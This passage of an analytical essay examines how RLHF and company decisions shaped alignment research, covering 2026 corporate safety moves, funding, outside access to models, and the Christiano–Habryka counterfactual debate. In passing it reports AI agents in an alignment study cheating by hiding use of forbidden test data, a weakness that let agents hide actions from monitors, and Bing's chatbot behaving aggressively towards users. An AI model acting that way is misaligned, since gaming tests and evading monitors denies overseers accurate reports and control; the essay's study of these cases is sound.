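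Safety staff had therefore gained authority partly because training had failed to make the models trustworthy. The defenders argue almost the reverse, that RLHF's success earned alignment researchers their influence.

The best evidence that researchers' ideas reached the top of OpenAI came at the end of November, when Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people until developers could show that their safeguards were good enough. The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This resembles the proposal on readable reasoning that Mikita Balesni had helped to draft in August, before OpenAI fired him, though nobody has shown that his draft led to the new policy. Altman and Brockman also argued for common rules because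 the September pause had set them back against competitors, which suggests that even executives who agree with their alignment staff may not keep acting on that advice unless competitors do the same.

### Anthropic's two decisions

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. That condition suggests competition was the reason, rather than any incident.

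Amodei ran the company and its staff included several of the field's best-known alignment researchers, yet it still dropped the promise. Its alignment researchers may have opposed the change and lost, or they may have agreed with it because they thought a pause by one company would achieve little while the others continued. In either case, having alignment researchers in senior posts was not enough to preserve a binding commitment.

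Nine months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would voluntarily delay pretraining its next model from November to January, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. He said no security incident or specific concern had prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his view that six weeks is "substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

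Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) teams. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. These people were leaving model-building for safety work, the opposite of what critics of RLHF describe. However, the company didn't say how many of the reassigned staff would work on alignment.

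This is the strongest case of influence among the decisions of 2026, because it delayed a model before anyone had found a fault in it. But the influence belonged to Amodei, who founded the company, and his announcement doesn't show what its alignment researchers had asked for. The company was also under outside pressure after several incidents alarmed the public, and Amodei was calling for laws that would slow his competitors too. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so the delay did not obviously frighten investors.

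The two decisions are consistent. In September, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic was far enough ahead with Claude Opus 5.5 to hold back its larger models for a while. If Anthropic still had that lead in November, it slowed down under conditions in which the February policy allowed a pause. A company that fell behind might choose differently, and Anthropic no longer has a pledge to prevent that.

### Money for independent research and money for staff

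Philanthropists were paying for alignment research before RLHF earned anything. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years from 2017, the year of the first RLHF paper. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through a single call for proposals. The increase followed ChatGPT's release, but also years of rapid progress in AI, which had worried Open Philanthropy since well before 2022.

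In December 2023, while its Superalignment team still existed, OpenAI offered outside researchers $10 million in grants for work on aligning superhuman systems. The British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and OpenAI later added $7.5 million. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, was at the institute when the project began. His career plausibly links RLHF to this public funding, though a government worried about powerful AI might have funded the research without him.

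OpenAI's $7.5 million would pay for about 280 fellowships at MATS's rate of $27,000 each for the stipend and computing, not counting mentors, offices and administration. That is a lot of money for independent researchers but very little for a frontier company. If we assume a technical employee costs $500,000 a year, the 100 people Anthropic moved in November would cost $50 million a year, more than six times as much.

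OpenAI and Anthropic both run fellowships for safety research. OpenAI launched its Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026, inviting outside researchers to do independent safety and alignment work at the company, The Next Web reports. An Anthropic fellow led the work on *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an automated system that fine-tunes language models to reduce safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias. The team released the code, so other researchers can use it without working for Anthropic.

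Company fellows are more independent than employees in some respects, since they have no product to ship. But the company chooses them, its staff often work on the papers, and a fellow who hopes for a permanent job there has a reason to avoid awkward subjects. We should therefore count company fellowships separately from grants to universities, even if both pay for equally good research.

### Research that needed a company's models

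Anthropic's August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) shows how much alignment research outsiders can already do, and where they have to stop. It investigated whether AI agents could find ways to correct bad behaviour in other models. The first author was an Anthropic fellow. Jan Hendrik Kirchner had worked on the weak-to-strong experiment at OpenAI and was continuing similar research at Anthropic.

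The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read earlier research, propose a training method, write it up and try it on a small model with public weights. They could see one another's results, and other programs checked that they weren't copying a stronger model's behaviour or using the test questions. Each test was scored mainly by the share of a gap closed, as in the weak-to-strong experiment, but here the gap ran from the model's score before training to a perfect score. A model that went from 40 to 85 per cent honest answers would have closed 75 per cent of it. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests, so they gained little by neglecting a difficult one. If they closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and 10 per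 cent on a third, the geometric mean would be 43 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 63.

The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, the team paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal in all seven cases.

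That comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The people had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85 per cent with 20 per cent for six researchers, but the 20 per cent is an average of the human proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The team caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of the runs, for instance by hiding their use of forbidden test data, and excluded those agents.

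Outsiders could have done nearly all of this. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. Each of the 150 attempts used one graphics processor for about half an hour, or about 75 hours in total. The human comparison probably cost more, at most about $34,000 for 28 researchers paid $150 an hour. The team has released its code. The agents also depended on other people's published research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals used the same known technique, which trains a model on its own answers that don't flatter the user.

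One part of the study did need Anthropic's help, because outsiders could not have run it without access to an unreleased model. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that closed 65 per cent of the safety gap using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released closed 72 per cent. This part of the study bears most directly on how companies will align their next models.

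Outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim that the method is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training, because only the company knows what that training involves. The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, since the normal training has to deal with many problems besides the ten in the study. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would need.

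Anthropic had already studied automation on scalable oversight, a problem closer to the limits of RLHF, in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026. Agents worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and they outperformed human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Anyone can study this problem by pairing a weak public model with a stronger one. Working at a company makes such experiments cheaper and quicker and lets researchers try them on the newest models, but a well-funded university group could also do useful work.

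In a pilot earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal defences, which they could not have done without access from the company. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products. The reviewers were not OpenAI employees, which shows that researchers can get this kind of access without joining a company, if the company agrees.

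### The costs of access

Needing the company's permission is the main drawback of working with its private systems. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published their findings in October, and they would need the company's cooperation to check them. Employees have even more to lose than outside researchers. Limits on publication were one reason Miles Brundage left OpenAI, and Tomek Korbak's disputed dismissal shows that the employer decides how much a researcher may tell outsiders.

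Companies sometimes let outside researchers publish unwelcome findings. METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published the estimate while Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down. Such work is more convincing than a company's own account, but METR could do it only because Anthropic had invited it to.

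Few organisations receive such invitations. METR has been inside both companies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has run its own tests on GPT-6 Astra. A doctoral student with a better idea usually has to test it on a public model, or apply for a fellowship and move to the company. This favours people who already know someone at a lab and lets the companies influence which outsiders build a reputation.

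Better security may worsen the inequality in access. Anthropic now trains its most sensitive models on highly restricted computers and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It has good safety reasons, since a stolen model could be dangerous, but each restriction also gives the company another reason to refuse outside researchers. One compromise would be to let outside groups run experiments on the company's machines. A university could then repeat the test on the early version of Opus 4.8 without holding a copy of the model, and check whether 2,400 examples account for most of the effect.

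## Would the same changes have happened without RLHF?

Alignment researchers might have wanted access to frontier models, and companies might have hired them to improve chatbots, even if nobody had developed RLHF. RLHF's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, argued about this effect in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release.

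### Christiano and Habryka

Christiano had written that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' income. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many of the remaining faults. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but by then companies would have plenty of reasons to develop it themselves.

Habryka was baffled, because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. For two years he had been telling safety researchers that their work removed an obstacle to selling language models. The biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things, and he thought this would be much harder to prevent by writing examples for a model to imitate than with RLHF.

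Christiano gave more of the credit to the chat format, the easy access and the better underlying model. Most people hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3, and he thought a version trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

They also disagreed about who else would have built it. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, who had moved from other reinforcement learning to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have made this or something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, so he was a poor example of what people without that motive would have done. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano and his colleagues hadn't influenced. He said the only other capabilities-focused lab to set one up between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was Anthropic, where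 many of the same people worked.

This is Habryka's best evidence, though he overstated it slightly. DeepMind had trained its Sparrow chatbot by 2022, but Geoffrey Irving had brought his RLHF experience there from OpenAI in 2019, so Sparrow isn't an independent case either. We also can't infer from this evidence how long other companies would have taken. They had little reason to refine a chatbot before anyone had shown that the public wanted one, and Christiano said that RLHF would have been done later, when it mattered.

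Christiano thought he and Habryka had a more general disagreement. He tends to explain technologies by fundamentals, while Habryka gives more weight to particular decisions and chance.

### Two comparisons with and without RLHF

OpenAI had sold two models that can be used to compare, roughly, training with and without reinforcement learning. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human-written answers and the model outputs that reviewers had rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, released just before ChatGPT, using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better.

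OpenAI said that different models might have different training data, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole improvement. The comparison also can't show what would have happened without any human feedback, because reviewers' ratings had shaped the older model too. One user who had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 found it unimpressive, but thought on the day ChatGPT came out that it was clearly better at conversation.

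Another comparison came in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, behaved aggressively towards users. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, but Habryka accepted an outsider's guess that it was trained without RLHF. If that was right, he argued, the best available substitute had produced something no company could sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA chatbot, neither trained with RLHF, did not.

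Both sides could be partly right. RLHF may improve typical answers only a little but do much more to prevent rare terrible ones, especially when users try to provoke them. Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't detect the second benefit, but large companies care about it a great deal. RLHF would then be more important commercially than Christiano thought, even though most of ChatGPT's popularity would have other causes.

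### "It would have happened anyway"

If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano believes, the safety researchers who developed it did little harm but also little good. One reader objected to him that his work was neutral if RLHF was inevitable and harmful if it wasn't.

Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way still matters. He thought this was the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. By developing RLHF early, his team could start sooner on the problems that came after it. They could also give companies a cleaner method, with a reward they could adjust, in place of improvised fixes. Even if RLHF was not inevitable, its harms would have to be weighed against its benefits.

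A simple formula helps here:

net effect = b · m − h · n

The early work brought the benefits forward by m months and the harms forward by n months. The benefits are worth b per month, and the harms do h in damage per month. If everything would have happened at the same time without that work, m and n are both zero, and so is the net effect.

Suppose b is 2 and h is 3. If the early work brought both commercial RLHF and its harder successors forward by 12 months, the net effect (bm − hn) is 24 − 36, or −12. But if companies were about to build commercial RLHF anyway, and nobody else would have started on the successors for years, the early work might have brought the successors forward by 24 months (m) and commercial RLHF by only 6 (n). The net effect is then 48 − 18, or +30.

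Christiano's argument holds only if something like the second set of numbers is right, and he gave reasons to expect that. Habryka was suspicious because he remembered safety researchers telling him that RLHF wasn't a commercial bottleneck and that their work on it probably wouldn't have happened without them. Both claims can be true only if companies would soon have developed the profitable part on their own, but the part useful for safety much later. Anyone who excuses the harm as inevitable also has to explain why the safety benefit wouldn't have come anyway.

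Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought it closer by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought eight to sixteen weeks. Christiano didn't think a week mattered much, because so little work to reduce AI risk was being done each week in 2018. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would hide how capable models already were, making progress slower at first but more abrupt later.

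*A note about differential technological development* explains why lost time may matter more than this. Some alignment problems may need people who can invent a new way of seeing them, which can take years no matter how many researchers join. If so, a week in 2018 was valuable even though few people were working on alignment then. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen close to when dangerous systems arrive, so he has less reason to worry about losing those early weeks.

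### The safety team that scaled up language models

The most obvious alternative explanation for ChatGPT's success is better base models, meaning models before any tuning. But safety researchers helped build those too, partly because of RLHF.

In a conversation Anthropic recorded among its founders, Dario Amodei called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the earlier models weren't smart enough for it. Another founder added that people had done the scaling work as part of the safety team Amodei started at OpenAI. They believed forecasting AI trends would help others take them, and safety, seriously. Amodei agreed.

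Anthropic presents itself as careful, so its founders have an interest in remembering the work this way. But Amodei told a journalist much the same thing in 2019, before Anthropic existed. He said he wanted a language model good enough for people to give it feedback and have a meaningful conversation with it about human values.

"The whole reason" is still too strong. Alec Radford developed the first GPT model without any connection to alignment. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to make the biggest bet possible. Amodei himself came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest route to AGI. Scaling laws predict how a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. Nick Joseph of Anthropic told 80,000 Hours that several of the company's founders had done much of the early work on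 these laws, and that this work had partly led to GPT-3.

If their account is even partly right, we can't treat base models and RLHF as separate causes. The hope of using RLHF helped to produce larger models, which then made RLHF useful. This may have mattered more than anything the algorithm did to a finished chatbot, but it came from RLHF's promise as research, years before the method had any commercial success.

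Scaling also looks less inevitable than RLHF. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a computer with 10,000 specialised chips when a project using a few dozen counted as large, and many OpenAI researchers doubted the idea or wanted to scale up more gradually. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT models, but its leaders didn't combine their language projects into one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. By contrast, once a model like GPT-3.5 existed, many engineers could have found a way to make it follow instructions.

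### What the rival explanations predict

Several causes can be important at once. Christiano first objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would explain far more change than had happened, then corrected his arithmetic. The variances of independent causes add up, so their combined effect is typically smaller than the sum of their individual effects. If 100 independent causes each tend to move some total up or down by 10, together they typically move it by √(100 × 10²), or 100, rather than 1,000. Each cause's typical effect is then a tenth of the combined effect, but each explains only 1 per cent of the variance.

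The causes here are not independent, so exact shares would be meaningless. They do lead us to expect different things.

| Explanation | When change should begin | Companies and universities | Research that should grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF's commercial success | After January 2022, mostly after ChatGPT | Biggest change at companies selling chatbots | Feedback tuning, at the expense of other work |
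| Commercial value in general | Whenever a training method starts to sell | Biggest change at companies | Whatever currently improves products |
| Better base models | After GPT-3, and again after later models | Change at both, if universities can get good models | Anything that needs a capable model, including debate |
| Companies' computing power | From about 2019, as training costs rise | Researchers move to companies | Experiments on the largest models |
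| High salaries | When companies begin competing for staff | Researchers leave universities and nonprofits | Whatever the highest bidder wants |
| General growth of AI | Gradually | Similar growth at both | Every area, at similar rates |
| Shorter forecasts of advanced AI | After surprising results | Growth at both, and at new nonprofits | Work that could help within a few years |
| Worry about existential risk | Before there is much money to make | Growth wherever worried people can find work | Oversight, interpretability and control, even without customers |

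The early dates are evidence against the idea that safety researchers joined companies because of RLHF's commercial success. One of Anthropic's founders recalled that in 2016 some people told him he would need to be extremely good at decision theory to help with AI safety. OpenAI told him he could help as an engineer, and he joined. At the time, OpenAI was still a nonprofit and the first RLHF paper had not appeared. His story fits a different explanation, that people worried about AI risk went where they could build things.

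Anthropic's founding is a stronger test because a whole group moved. According to Contrary Research, Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed. He left more than a year before InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's API and almost two years before ChatGPT, so the founders can't have been following RLHF's commercial success. In an interview for *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), Amodei said they had no idea how they would make money.

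Anthropic's founders may have left OpenAI to pursue RLHF itself, which two of them had helped to develop. The Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* describes a group that had worked together on safety papers and GPT-3 and wanted to build steerable, interpretable and reliable systems. They also distrusted Altman. Scaling laws implied that the cost of a frontier model would keep rising, so a group that wanted its own company had to leave soon. The need for computing power explains that part of the timing better than RLHF does.

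Money doesn't easily explain Anthropic's early interpretability research. Amodei later said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that interpretability had no commercial value for about the first four years that Anthropic worked on it, yet the company had a team for it. The work may have helped with recruitment, but concern about existential risk is the simpler explanation.

OpenAI's customers had been using InstructGPT models, which were trained with RLHF, by default for ten months when ChatGPT appeared, and those models had not caused nearly as much excitement. RLHF may have been necessary for ChatGPT, but it clearly wasn't enough to cause that excitement by itself. At about the same time, several other groups were teaching models to follow instructions without reinforcement learning.

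RLHF better explains what researchers published. By yearly keyword counts, papers on RLHF and related methods were equivalent to 7 per cent of safety papers in 2021 and 46 per cent in 2024. General growth would have left that share roughly unchanged, and it also can't explain why safety's share of papers at the main machine learning conferences rose so much. But interpretability kept growing too, which fits better models and greater worry about risk more easily than it fits RLHF displacing all other research. Research on debate had to wait for stronger base models with or without RLHF, as the unofficial interview notes *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI* also record.

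Computing power best explains the difference between companies and universities. When OpenAI was preparing GPT-3, doctoral students at MIT and Stanford considered ten chips a luxury. A researcher who wanted to study the largest models had to work with a company, whether the subject was RLHF or something with no noticeable effect for customers.

The effect of salaries is harder to test, partly because they rose while other things were changing too. Pay could also affect what researchers believe. One sceptic argued that well-paid, prestigious jobs at AI companies give people a reason to think that ordinary deep learning will solve alignment. Asking those people why they took their jobs wouldn't reveal such an effect. Comparing researchers who had similar views before they received offers would be more informative, but nobody seems to have collected that data.

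### After training moved beyond RLHF

If RLHF itself caused the changes, they should have weakened as developers came to rely more on AI feedback and tasks with checkable answers. If the cause was instead that companies draw researchers to whatever improves a product, the changes should have continued with the newer methods.

AI feedback isn't a clean test of what would have happened without RLHF, because some of the people who developed RLHF also developed AI feedback. In the recorded conversation, Anthropic's founders describe constitutional AI, their version of the method, as one of the company's first big research ideas. Early versions were complicated, but the team found that it could rely largely on a model's skill at multiple-choice questions. The method kept much of RLHF's structure, so researchers who switched to it were still doing similar work.

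The shift to checkable tasks is a better test, because DeepSeek, which helped make them central to training, did not grow out of the alignment field. At OpenAI, the movement towards product and model-building teams continued after this shift, with the reorganisations of August 2025 and July 2026. Since RLHF was becoming less central, commercial value in general explains these moves better than RLHF in particular.

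Another explanation is that RLHF had already created large post-training teams, which kept adding people after their methods changed. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a comparable company that built its post-training team around checkable tasks from the start, and no frontier company is an obvious example.

Anthropic doesn't fit either explanation well. It used the newer methods too, and had even more commercial success by 2026, but it moved engineers from product and model-building work to safety-related jobs. Commercial value gives a company a reason to direct researchers towards products, but leaders who are worried about risk or under public pressure can still choose otherwise.

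Alignment researchers changed what they studied as training methods changed. At OpenAI, they studied cheating on programming tests and the monitoring of written reasoning. They were again following the methods that companies used, but much of this work was meant to find failures that a higher product score could hide. A worried researcher would choose the same problems without commercial encouragement, because the methods companies use are the ones most likely to produce a dangerous system.

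The published record partly supports this. After three years of rapid growth, the share of safety papers on RLHF and related methods stayed at about 46 or 47 per cent from 2024 to 2025, while interpretability's share rose. One year is too little to establish a trend, and papers often appear long after researchers choose their subjects. Someone who objects to behavioural training in general would also say that companies' methods haven't broadened at all, because rewarding correct programs is still behavioural training.

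### Claims nobody can test

Parts of this dispute could still be settled. A company could train two copies of the same base model, one with RLHF and one only on example conversations, then see which one users kept using and which they could provoke into saying something terrible. This would measure what RLHF adds to a product today, though it couldn't recreate the surprise of 2022. Hiring records could show whether safety researchers moved after a pay rise, a new model or a change in training methods.

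No experiment can show what Schulman would have done if someone had persuaded him in 2020 that RLHF would speed up commercial AI, and even Schulman could only guess.

No one can find out when a company with no connection to OpenAI's safety researchers would have developed RLHF. The first paper was public from 2017, and several of the people who knew the method best had changed employers by 2021, so there was no isolated group to compare. No one can find out what Google would have done without GPT-3 or ChatGPT to react to, either. Confident claims that safety researchers brought the AI race forward by years, or hardly at all, therefore depend on which imagined history someone finds more plausible.

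The claim about lost research is even harder to test. Critics believe that the people who made RLHF work could have used those years to find a better approach to alignment. We can estimate how many more papers they would have written on other subjects, but we can't know whether any of those papers would have contained a better approach.
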